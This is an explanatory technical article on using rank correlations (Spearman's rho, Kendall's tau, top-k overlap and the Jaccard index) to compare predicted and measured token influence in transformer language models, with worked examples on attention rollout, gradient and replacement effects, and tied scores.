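# Using rank correlation to compare predicted and measured token influence in transformers

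## The two sets of scores and why their ranks are compared

A transformer language model reads text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Some parts of the input affect those probabilities much more than others. Token attribution gives each piece of the input, or token, a score for how much it matters. Researchers can measure these scores by changing a token, or taking a derivative with respect to it, and recording how far the output moves. They can also predict the scores from the model's attention weights or from a theory of how information passes through its layers, which takes less computation. To test a prediction, they compare it with a measurement and usually report the agreement as one rank correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on how the two sets of scores order the tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) made such a comparison on 2,000 sentences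 in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, and later work has largely kept the format.

### Inside a transformer

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up each token in a learned table to get its embedding, a vector of numbers. After that, it works with one vector per position in the sequence.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the transformer as a running sum. Each layer adds two updates to the vector at each position without overwriting it, so the old vector carries through to the next layer. This carry-over is called the residual connection. Attention supplies one update, a weighted sum of transformed vectors from several positions, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. A small feedforward network computes the other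 from that position's vector alone.

A layer's attention weights form a matrix A, in which the entry in row i and column j measures how much position i takes from position j. A layer has one such matrix per attention head, and most of the predictions below average them. Models that generate text also have a causal mask, which sets the entry to zero whenever j comes after i, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

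After the last layer, the model converts the vector at a position into logits, one unbounded number for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because a token can be decisive for one prediction and irrelevant to the next, any statement about its influence must specify the output position, which is the position whose prediction is being explained.

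### Predicting influence without measuring it

Predicted influence can be very crude. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, include a baseline that scores each token by the inverse of its distance from the output position and ignores the text altogether. The standard prediction that does use the model's own weights is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced. For a model with n layers:

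Rₖ = (1 − λ)I + λAₖ for each layer k

P = Rₙ ⋯ R₂R₁

predicted influence of token s on output position t = P(t, s), the entry in row t and column s

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection because it leaves every position unchanged. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on attention. Each row of P sums to one, so row t divides a fixed total of influence among the tokens.

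This example uses three tokens, two layers and λ = ½. The table shows made-up attention weights beside the rows that result from mixing them with the identity matrix.

| Receiving position | A₁ | R₁ | A₂ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |

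With position 3 as the output position, the scores come from the last row of R₂ multiplied by R₁:

- token 1: 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.25
- token 2: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.27
- token 3: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Each product corresponds to one route. Information from token 1 can stay at position 1 for the first layer and move to position 3 in the second (0.10), pass through position 2 (0.09), or move to position 3 in the first layer and stay there (0.06). Rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds the products.

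Setting λ = 1 removes the residual connection. The same attention weights then give 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12, which reverses the order of the three tokens. Abnar and Zuidema fixed λ at one half. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) instead estimate it for each layer from the sizes of the residual and attention vectors. They also prove that, under a mild ordering condition on the attention weights, a smaller λ always shifts rollout towards recent tokens, as it does here.

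Rollout has no term for the feedforward networks or the normalisation steps between blocks, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of propagation through attention only. Rollout also counts a large attention weight in full even when the vector it multiplies contributes almost nothing. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, correct for this by multiplying each weight by the size of the attention head's output.

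Jin and colleagues keep the mixed weights with λ = ½ but score a token by its single best route. Each link's resistance is one divided by its weight, a route's resistance is the sum of its links' resistances, and the token's score is one divided by the lowest route resistance. In the example, token 1's best route runs through position 2 and has a resistance of 1/0.3 + 1/0.3 ≈ 6.7, so its score is 0.15. Tokens 2 and 3 score 0.21 and 0.34. These scores differ from rollout's, but the order of the tokens is the same.

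### Measuring influence

Both common measurements start from a scalar output f. This is often the log-probability of a particular next token, but it can also be a logit margin, which is the logit of the answer minus the logit of a chosen alternative. We write xₛ for the embedding of token s.

gradient influence of token s = ‖∂f/∂xₛ‖

The derivative has as many components as the embedding, and its norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) reduces them to one number. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) interprets the norm geometrically as the most that a tiny change to the embedding could shift the output, per unit of the change's length. One backward pass through the model gives the norm for every token. A common variant, gradient × input, takes the dot product of the derivative and the embedding, so its score can be positive or negative.

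replacement effect of token s = f(original prompt) − f(prompt with token s replaced)

A positive value means that the original token supported the output. Jin and colleagues replace each token with another of the same class, such as a letter with an unused letter or a filler word with a different filler word, and do this twice with different random substitutes. Their f is a logit margin on synthetic lookup tasks and a log-probability on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Measuring influence this way takes a forward pass per token, and predicted scores are useful mainly because they are faster to compute. In unbatched runs on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the measurements took 4.4 seconds per prompt, while the predicted scores took about a millisecond.

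Other researchers change the token differently. Abnar and Zuidema replace it with an unknown-word marker. Herasimchyk and colleagues set its embedding to zero and leave the positions alone. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), who work with image patches in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, delete the token because a model may react to an artificial filler value rather than to the absence of the information. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) raises a similar worry about text, where both masking and removal can produce inputs unlike anything in training. Deleting a word from a sentence also shifts every later word one position earlier, so deletion isn't neutral for text either.

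The choice of f can also change the token ranking. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists five things that an attribution has to specify, including the model score it explains and the tokens eligible to receive credit. Nguyen finds that changing such choices can substantially reorder the tokens.

### Why the two measurements can disagree

Gradient influence concerns an infinitesimal change and the replacement effect an actual one. Let δ be the step from the original token's embedding to the substitute's. A Taylor expansion gives

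f(xₛ + δ) − f(xₛ) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where g is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. (The replacement effect is this quantity with its sign flipped.)

Even if the model were exactly linear, so that only g·δ remained, the two measurements could rank tokens differently. The dot product equals ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the step, while gradient influence is ‖g‖ alone. The gradient norm is the size of the effect of a unit step in the worst possible direction, and substituting an actual word seldom produces a step in that direction. For a step of length one, a token with gradient norm 2 whose substitute lies nearly at right angles to the gradient (cos θ = 0.1) has an effect of size 0.2, while a token with gradient norm 1 and a well-aligned substitute (cos θ = 0.9) has an effect of size 0.9.

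Real models are not linear, and swapping one word for another is a large step. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) bounds the error of the linear estimate for interventions on a model's internal components, and the part of the bound due to curvature grows with the size of the intervention. The estimate is especially unreliable at the attention softmax, which turns raw attention scores into weights. When one weight is close to 1, the softmax is nearly flat, so its derivative is close to zero even where a large change in the scores would redirect the attention entirely. *AtP* (2024) reports that gradient estimates missed many components with large true effects, especially components that feed into the softmax.

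Redundancy causes a related problem. If two positions offer interchangeable information, shifting a little attention from one to the other doesn't change the output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the derivative with respect to the raw attention score is then nearly zero, even when the output depends heavily on the attention weight. Replacement can also miss influence when information is redundant. If a prompt states a fact twice, replacing one copy may have no effect because the model can still use the other.

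Gradient scores also depend on the model's confidence. The gradient of a log-probability approaches zero when the model is almost certain of the token, so every context token looks unimportant for an easy prediction, as *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) points out. This has a limited effect on a ranking within one prompt, since all the scores shrink together. It has a larger effect on an average of raw scores over prompts, because the confident prompts contribute very little to it.

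Although neither measurement is simply a word's true influence, replacing a word directly tests what the model would have answered had that word been different, while the gradient approximates this.

### What ranks keep and what they lose

Rollout scores are shares of a total of one, gradient influence is measured in units of output per unit of embedding length, and a replacement effect is a difference in log-probability or in logits. There is no standard conversion between these units, and many predictions don't imply one. For example, the resistance argument of Jin and colleagues implies an order among tokens, but not that a token with twice the score should have twice the effect. Comparing ranks tests whether the measured effects follow that order.

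A token's rank is its position when the tokens are sorted by score. Ranks don't change under an increasing transformation, meaning a function h for which a > b always implies h(a) > h(b), as long as the same h applies to every token. For example, taking logarithms of positive scores, squaring them or multiplying them all by the same positive constant leaves every rank unchanged.

This invariance is often desirable. When Erramilli used gradient estimates to predict the effects of larger interventions on model components, the predictions had an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.818. Multiplying every estimate by one fitted constant raised R² to 0.960, so much of the error was in scale. The correction did not change the ranking of the components.

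Comparing ranks discards all information about the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a theory predicts scores of 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25 for three tokens whose measured effects are 6.0, 0.02 and 0.01. The ranks agree perfectly, even though the weakest token has about half the influence of the strongest according to the theory and only one six-hundredth according to the measurement.

When a theory does imply magnitudes, it should be tested with a metric that is sensitive to them. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024), which addresses the related problem of scoring training examples, uses cosine similarity as its main metric because its derivations concern signed magnitudes. It uses a rank correlation as a supplement.

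### Signed or absolute effects

A replacement effect can be negative, as when replacing a misleading word makes the correct answer more likely. If that effect is large, the word ranks at the bottom by signed effect, below words that have no effect, but near the top by absolute effect. Taking absolute values is not an increasing transformation, so it can change the ranks. The analyst therefore has to choose between signed and absolute effects before ranking, because the choice can't be corrected from the ranks afterwards.

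Rollout and gradient norms are never negative, so they cannot show that a token counts against the output, and it makes sense to compare them with absolute effects. Jin and colleagues use the mean absolute change as their main measurement and the signed change as a secondary one, on which their method's correlations are noticeably lower. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which studies features inside a model, likewise compares absolute scores where one of its methods produces no sign. Taking absolute values before averaging can also give a different result from taking them afterward. If two substitutes for the same token give effects of +2 and −2, the mean absolute effect is 2 and the absolute value of the mean is 0.

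Taking absolute values also removes some of the protection that ranks seem to offer. For example, a model might have only two possible answers, with the correct one leading by a logit margin of 2. Replacing token A raises the margin to 5, and replacing token B lowers it to 0.

| Token replaced | Effect on margin | Effect on log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −0.12 |
| B | +2 | +0.57 |

With two answers, the log-probability increases with the margin, so the signed effects rank B above A in both columns. The absolute effects rank A first by margin (3 against 2) but B first by log-probability (0.57 against 0.12), because the log-probability had little room to rise when A was replaced. Two studies that both report correlations with absolute replacement effects may therefore have ranked the same tokens in different orders if one used the margin and the other the log-probability.

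### Tokens in one prompt, or positions on average

The scores being compared can measure the influence of each token in a particular prompt, or the average influence of each position regardless of which word fills it. Jin and colleagues rank 12 tokens within each prompt. Herasimchyk and colleagues average the gradient influence at each of 256 positions over 1,000 prompts, which gives a single curve for the model, called a position profile. They state that their target is systematic position bias, not attribution for a specific input.

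Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the other. For models with ALiBi, a position scheme that lowers attention steadily with distance, Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the content-dependent part of the attention weights out of their prediction and average λ over the corpus, so the predicted curve is the same for every prompt of a given length. That curve may match the average profile closely, but it would not change if the answer moved from the fifth word to the fiftieth. Conversely, if the decisive word falls at a random place in each prompt, a method could pick it out every time while the average profile stayed almost flat.

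Maiorca and colleagues do the most to separate the effect of position from that of the text. Before correlating two sets of scores for a document, they subtract the average score at each relative position, so any remaining agreement must come from the text.

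## What Spearman, Kendall and top-k overlap each reward

Each item, whether a token in one prompt or a position in a profile, has two ranks, one by predicted influence and one by measured influence. Most researchers use Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ or the overlap between the two lists of highest-ranked items to summarise how well the ranks agree. These statistics weight mistakes differently, so the choice of statistic can change which of two theories appears to predict influence better.

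In this made-up example, two theories, P and Q, each rank eight tokens whose measured influences add up to 1. Rank 1 is the most influential token.

| Token | Measured influence | Measured rank | Rank under P | Rank under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.08 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.04 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| E | 0.03 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| F | 0.02 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| G | 0.018 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
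| H | 0.012 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

P ranks the three most influential tokens correctly and the other five in reverse order. Q ranks A fourth, although A has three times the influence of any other token, and keeps the rest in the right order.

### Spearman's ρ

For scores without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tokens and d is the difference between a token's two ranks. This is a shortcut for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the ranks, and it fails when tokens tie.

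P displaces D and H by four places each and E and G by two each, so Σd² = 40 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 240/504 = 0.52. Q displaces A by three places and B, C and D by one each, so Σd² = 12 and ρ = 0.86.

Spearman's ρ squares each displacement, so one displacement of four places lowers it as much as sixteen displacements of one place, wherever in the ranking they occur. Suppose Q had ranked A correctly but moved H up from eighth place to fifth, pushing E, F and G down by one each. Its ρ would still be 0.86, even though those four tokens together have only 8% of the influence.

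### Kendall's τ

Kendall's τ compares tokens in pairs:

τ = (S − O) / (n(n − 1)/2)

S is the number of pairs that both scores put in the same order, and O is the number they put in opposite orders. Eight tokens form 28 pairs. P reverses the 10 pairs among D to H, so τ = (18 − 10)/28 = 0.29. Q reverses only A's pairs with B, C and D, so τ = (25 − 3)/28 = 0.79.

Kendall's τ gives the probability that the theory correctly orders two randomly chosen tokens. That probability is (1 + τ)/2, which is 64% for P and 89% for Q.

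Like τ, ρ counts wrongly ordered pairs, but it gives more weight to pairs that are far apart in the measured ranking. Without ties, Σd² is twice the sum of the distances in that ranking between the two tokens of each wrongly ordered pair. For Q those distances are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, half of its Σd² of 12. ρ exceeds τ whenever the wrongly ordered pairs are closer together on average than all pairs, which are (n + 1)/3 places apart on average. With eight tokens that average is 3, and the wrongly ordered pairs average 2 places apart under both P and Q. When a theory is roughly right, most of the wrongly ordered pairs are close together, so ρ is usually higher than τ.

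Random orders average 0 on both statistics, because every order has a reverse that scores the same with the opposite sign. (Single random orders of eight tokens still scatter widely, with a standard deviation of 0.38 for ρ and 0.29 for τ.)

Each token has less effect on Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ as the number of tokens, n, grows. Suppose a theory ranks the most influential token last and orders all the others perfectly. Then ρ = 1 − 6/(n + 1) and τ = 1 − 4/n. With eight tokens these are 0.33 and 0.50, but with 100 tokens they are 0.94 and 0.96. On a long prompt, a theory can therefore have a near-perfect correlation and still miss the most influential token.

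### Top-k overlap

Top-k overlap considers only the k highest-ranked tokens on each side:

top-k overlap = (number of tokens in both top-k lists) / k

P's top three are A, B and C, the same as the measured top three, so its top-3 overlap is 1. Q's top three are B, C and D, so its overlap is 2/3. Q is clearly the better theory by ρ and τ, but P is better by top-3 overlap.

P is better for identifying which words drove the output. Its top three tokens have 88% of the measured influence, compared with 32% for Q's. The overlap of 2/3 overstates Q's quality, because it would be the same if Q had left out C instead of A. (Weighted rank statistics and correlations of the raw scores do distinguish these cases.) Top-k overlap also ignores the order within each list and all tokens ranked below the top k.

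If the predicted order is random, each token in its top k has a probability of k/n of also being in the measured top k, so the expected overlap is k/n. For three tokens out of eight that is 0.38, so an overlap of 0.4 would be barely above chance, while a ρ of 0.4 would be above its chance average of 0.

The result also depends heavily on k:

| k | Chance level | Overlap for P | Overlap for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
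| 1 | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1 |

Changing k from 3 to 4 reverses the result, and for k from 5 to 7, P scores slightly below chance.

### Why values of ρ and τ from different papers don't compare

A ρ of 0.48 in one paper and a τ of 0.33 in another can describe the same strength of association. Croux and Dehon (2010), in *Influence functions of the Spearman and Kendall correlation measures*, give the values for large samples from a bivariate normal distribution (a joint bell curve for two variables) with Pearson correlation r:

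ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2)

τ = (2/π) arcsin(r)

| r | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Influence scores are rarely close to normal, so these formulas don't reliably convert one statistic into the other. In the eight-token example, converting P's τ would give a ρ of 0.42, when the true value is 0.52. Converting Q's would give 0.94 instead of 0.86. The only safe way to compare two papers is to compute the same statistic from both sets of scores.

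Croux and Dehon mainly study robustness, or how far a few outliers can shift a correlation. They prove that a small amount of contamination has a bounded effect on ρ and τ, however extreme the outliers, but an unbounded effect on Pearson's correlation. They also simulated samples of 100 observations with a true correlation of 0.8, converting all the estimates to the same scale. Without outliers, the root-mean-square error was about 0.04 for all three. When they replaced 1% of the observations with extreme outliers, it rose to 0.37 for Pearson's correlation, 0.07 for ρ and 0.05 for τ. With 5% outliers, the errors were 1.01, 0.26 and 0.17. They conclude that τ is preferable because it is more robust than ρ and slightly more precise on clean data.

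This is a good argument for τ when the outliers are errors. In token attribution, though, the most extreme token is often the one the analyst is looking for. Q scores 0.86 despite misplacing A because any single token's effect is limited. So the result supports τ over ρ as a summary of the whole ranking, but it doesn't support either of them over top-k overlap.

### From attention weights to top features

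In an early and much-discussed comparison of this kind, *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) used τ to compare attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving each word out. The models were recurrent networks, which read text one word after another, with a single attention layer on top. The mean τ between attention and gradients was below 0.5 on every dataset, and about zero on one question-answering task. Gradients and leave-one-out effects agreed better with each other, by 0.2 to 0.25, than either did with attention. With a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, the mean τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the recurrent network mixes information between positions before attention is applied.

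They also report the share of texts in which τ was statistically significant, and warn that this share depends largely on text length. On movie-review sentences averaging 19 tokens, the mean τ was about 0.35 and roughly half the correlations were significant. On news articles averaging 761 tokens, the mean τ was 0.24, but 99% of the correlations were significant. A high share of significant correlations is therefore weak evidence of strong agreement.

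Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, started from what users of attribution methods care about. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 called the set of top features the most critical information, and participants typically looked at the top five to ten. Nearly all of them (24) thought that raw scores from different methods were not directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned the answers into six measures:

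- feature agreement, which is top-k overlap
- rank agreement, the share of the top k that also have exactly the same rank in both lists
- sign agreement, the share of the top k that appear in both lists with the same sign
- signed rank agreement, which requires the same rank and the same sign
- Spearman's ρ over a chosen set of features
- pairwise rank agreement, the share of pairs in the same order, which equals (1 + τ)/2 without ties

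Rank agreement is strict about position. At k = 3, P scores 1 and Q scores 0, because all of Q's top three tokens are in the wrong position.

These measures have different chance levels, which makes some of the findings hard to interpret. On a dataset with seven features, Krishna and colleagues set k to 5. Any two lists of five out of seven features must share at least three, so feature agreement can't be lower than 0.60, and random lists average 0.71. Random rankings average 0.50 on pairwise rank agreement and only 0.14 on rank agreement. Krishna and colleagues observe that feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be higher than the other measures, but these two also have the highest chance levels, so the pattern may reflect the measures more than the explanations. The text results are easier to judge because k was 11, a quarter of the average text length, which puts chance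 feature agreement at roughly 0.25. The plain gradient and gradient × input had a feature agreement of 0.61, well above chance.

Pairwise rank agreement can also make poor agreement look moderate. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks so that different attribution methods would agree more, and raised the pairwise agreement between two of them from 56% to 79%. Without ties, that is a rise in τ from 0.12 to 0.58, so the two methods barely agreed at first. Their version of ρ ranks features by absolute score, and in one of their examples it is 1.00 while Pearson's correlation on the signed scores is −0.83. Readers therefore need to know what was ranked as well as which statistic was used.

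### Choosing k

In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) examined how agreement changes with k. They applied six attribution methods to DistilBERT, a small transformer they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement rose with k for pairs of methods that had low or medium agreement. The two methods that agreed best, both of which perturb the input, stood out most at small k. The ranking of method pairs by agreement is therefore clearest at small k, but a single k can't describe it fully.

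Kamp and colleagues also point out that overlap at a fixed k is biased by sentence length, since any two top-k lists become more alike as k approaches the number of tokens. Their inputs ranged from 5 to 113 tokens. With k = 4, the overlap expected by chance is 0.80 for the shortest input and 0.04 for the longest, so the average overlap over a dataset depends partly on its mix of lengths.

Setting k as a share of each prompt, such as the top 10%, keeps the overlap expected by chance constant, but the number of influential tokens may not grow with the prompt. If three tokens determine the answer in a prompt of 1,000, the top 10% contains those three and 97 others whose order may be mostly noise. A theory that ranked those three first and the rest at random would score about 0.12 with k = 100 and 1 with k = 3.

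A fixed k is therefore better when the number of decisive tokens is roughly known, or when a person will see a fixed number of highlighted words. A fixed share of the tokens is better when the prompts differ greatly in length and influence is spread widely. With a fixed k, rescaling each prompt's overlap to (overlap − k/n)/(1 − k/n) gives a score of 0 for chance overlap and 1 for perfect agreement. At k = 3, Q's overlap of 0.67 becomes 0.47.

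Some researchers let the scores determine k. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) uses the smallest set of words that accounts for t% of the total attribution. In the example, A and B are enough for t = 80. The study varies t over its whole range and compares the overlap with a chance baseline at each value, so it doesn't rely on one cut-off. At t = 98, for instance, the overlap exceeds 0.8 simply because the sets include most of the text. The disadvantage is that squaring all the scores would change the sets without changing any rank.

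Kamp and colleagues instead select local peaks, tokens that score higher than both of their neighbours and above the sentence average. This selected an average of 4.5 tokens for one method and 7.3 for another, compared with the average of 4 that human annotators highlighted. Selecting peaks brought the two gradient methods that had agreed least with the others into closer agreement with them, but it had no advantage over a fixed k above 5. It also leaves out the token with the second-highest score in a sentence if that token is next to the highest-scoring one.

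### Overlap as a share of k, or the Jaccard index

Many studies divide the number of shared tokens by the size of the combined list instead of by k. The result is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. When both lists have k tokens,

Jaccard index = overlap / (2 − overlap)

Q's top three and the measured top three share two of four distinct tokens, so their Jaccard index is 0.50, compared with an overlap of 0.67. Kamp and colleagues use agreement@k, which scores each token by the share of methods that selected it, then averages over the tokens that at least one method selected. For two methods, this is halfway between the Jaccard index and 1, so Q would score 0.75, and two lists with nothing in common would score 0.50.

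Readers can misjudge top-k results if they overlook how overlap is calculated. *XU-RS* (2026), which checks whether repeated attribution runs agree, requires an average overlap of at least 0.75 among the top 20 tokens, measured as the fraction of shared positions. That is 15 tokens out of 20, which would give a Jaccard index of only 0.60. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) also compares top-20 lists but uses the Jaccard index, so its values need converting before they are compared with the 0.75 threshold.

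For one prompt and one k, overlap and the Jaccard index always put theories in the same order, but their averages over several prompts may not. Suppose k = 10 and one theory correctly predicts 10 of the top tokens in one prompt and 4 in another, while a second theory predicts 8 and 7. The second theory has the higher mean overlap, 0.75 against 0.70, but the lower mean Jaccard index, 0.60 against 0.63, because the Jaccard index rises faster near perfect agreement. The chance level of the Jaccard index is also harder to calculate, because putting the chance overlap into the formula gives the wrong value. When k = 3 and the prompt has eight tokens, the chance overlap is 3/8, which the formula converts to 0.23, but the correct chance level is 0.26.

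Dividing the number of shared tokens by k is simpler when both lists have the same length, since the result is the share of tokens found. The Jaccard index is more useful when the lengths differ, as they do when each list holds the peaks, or the tokens that make up a set share of total attribution. But lists of four and seven tokens still can't score above 4/7.

### What recent studies report

Spearman's ρ is still common, but researchers increasingly add a statistic for the top of the ranking. Jin and colleagues report the mean ρ over prompts and also count how often the answer word ranks first among the 12 scored tokens. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, their method ranked it first in 55 of 64 prompts for one model and 60 of 64 for another. Random guessing would rank it first in about 5, and none of the three baselines exceeded 13. On synthetic tasks they report AUROC, the probability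 that a randomly chosen relevant token outranks a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Their method scores 0.95 to 0.99, where chance is 0.5. These counts and AUROC scores are easier to interpret than the mean ρ of 0.52 to 0.68, which also depends on the order of tokens with little influence.

*MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit for an answer among retrieved documents, chooses its statistic to suit the reference. It uses the Jaccard index to compare its results with human labels, which only mark documents as relevant or not. To compare them with an attribution method that takes more compute and ranks all the documents, it uses τ-b, a version of τ that allows for ties. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) tests whether single-token effects add up to the effect of changing several tokens together. It reports ρ alongside cosine similarity and a weighted measure of sign agreement,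 because both the sizes and the ranking of the effects matter for selecting tokens.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compare scores for training documents using ρ, τ and rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list. They argue that correlations over a full ranking miss a looser kind of agreement about which of two documents matters more, so they train a small classifier to predict one method's ordering of random pairs from another method's score differences. However, τ already measures how often two methods order pairs the same way. The classifier has one input and no intercept, so it can do little except follow the other method's order or reverse it, and its accuracy should be close to (1 + |τ|)/2. An accuracy of 65% would then reflect the same agreement as a |τ| of about 0.30, even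 though it looks higher.

For position profiles, some authors supplement or replace ρ with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far influence must be moved along the sequence to turn one profile into the other. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports both for a theory of untrained transformers, with ρ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.02 over 2,048 positions. The theory predicts a separate spike of influence at the final position, caused by the residual connections. A version without the spike that ranked the final position last and the other 2,047 perfectly would still have a ρ of 0.997, so ρ provides almost no test of that part of the theory. The distance would increase noticeably if the missing spike held a substantial share of the influence.

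Chowdhury also quotes correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 for the theory of Herasimchyk and colleagues, whose paper now reports Wasserstein distances instead. A distance of 1 corresponds to moving all the influence from one end of the prompt to the other. Their prediction is on average 0.09 from the measured profile, compared with 0.60 for rollout with λ fixed at one half.

### The question each statistic answers

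| Statistic | Question | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | How close are all the tokens to their measured ranks, with large displacements counting most? | 0 |
| Kendall's τ | How much more often does the theory order two random tokens correctly than incorrectly? | 0 |
| Top-k overlap | What share of the k most influential tokens does the theory find? | k/n |

Top-k overlap is the right measure for highlighting five words for a reader (k = 5) or keeping the 200 most influential tokens of a long prompt (k = 200). A theory meant to explain the whole ranking should be tested with Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ. τ is easier to interpret and more robust, but ρ makes it easier to compare results with the many studies that already use it.

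None of these statistics shows whether the order of two particular tokens is dependable, so an analyst who cares about a specific pair has to check it directly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a test that ranked the words of ten sentences by attention in slightly altered copies of one model. The mean ρ between copies was 0.64, yet 88% of neighbouring word pairs changed order in more than 10% of cases.

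Because the statistics can disagree, it is more informative to report τ or ρ together with top-k overlap, using a k chosen before seeing the results. In the example, P's τ of 0.29 and top-3 overlap of 1 indicate that it finds the important tokens but misorders the rest. Q's τ of 0.79 and top-3 overlap of 0.67 indicate a mostly correct order with a mistake near the top. Only the measured scores show that the token missing from Q's top three has 60% of the influence.

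## Tied scores

The formulas for ρ and τ given so far assume that every token has a different score. When several tokens share a score, the analyst has to choose how to rank them or use the software's default, and this choice can change ρ by several tenths.

### Where ties come from

Some theories predict ties. A theory might only separate the tokens that matter from those that don't, or predict high influence at both ends of a prompt and equal influence everywhere in between.

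A model's architecture can also cause ties. In sliding-window attention, each position attends only to the last w positions, including itself, so information can travel at most L(w − 1) positions through L layers. With w = 4 and two layers, it can travel 6 positions. The first 13 tokens of a 20-token prompt then have exactly zero influence on the last position, both in rollout and in any accurate measurement.

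Rounding is a third cause of ties. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. Between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so if the logits are in that range, every replacement effect on a logit is a multiple of 0.125 and many small effects become zero. Confident predictions make ties more likely because bfloat16 rounds any probability above about 0.998 to 1, whose logarithm is 0. If the model stays that confident whichever word the analyst replaces, all the effects on the log probability are tied at zero.

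Tokenisers split many words into several tokens. If a method scores whole words and the analyst copies each word's score to its tokens, the tokens within each word tie.

Scores that are almost equal cause a different problem, because their order may be mostly noise. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) correlate two rankings of a model's layers and say that flattening either set of scores drives the correlation towards zero. Flattening that preserved the order would leave ρ unchanged. The correlation falls only when the remaining differences are so small that noise changes the order or rounding produces ties.

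### Formulas that allow for ties

Suppose a theory predicts only that tokens A, B and C matter and D to H do not. On the eight-token data, where measured influence falls from A to H, this theory puts no pair of tokens in the wrong order, but it leaves 13 of the 28 pairs tied.

The usual treatment for Spearman's ρ is to give tied tokens the average of the ranks they occupy together. A, B and C occupy ranks 1 to 3, so each gets 2, and D to H each get 6. ρ is then the Pearson correlation of the ranks:

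ρ = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

where p and m are a token's predicted and measured ranks, and p̄ and m̄ are their means. Here ρ = 30/√(30 × 42) = 0.85. The shortcut formula with Σd² gives 0.86, which is close, but its error grows with the number of ties. For a two-level theory that correctly picks out the top 3 of 100 tokens, the shortcut gives 0.54 and the correct value is 0.30.

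A second version, ρ-a, is the average ρ over all the ways of breaking the ties at random. No simulation is necessary, because ρ-a has the same numerator and a fixed denominator:

ρ-a = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) / ((n³ − n)/12)

The denominator of ρ-a is the value both sums of squares would have without ties, 42 for eight tokens, so ρ-a = 30/42 = 0.71. Ties reduce the spread of the ranks. Ordinary ρ divides by this reduced spread and ρ-a does not, so ρ-a is never further from zero than ordinary ρ. *Degree-degree dependencies in directed networks with heavy-tailed degrees* (2013) derives the factor between the two, which depends only on the ties.

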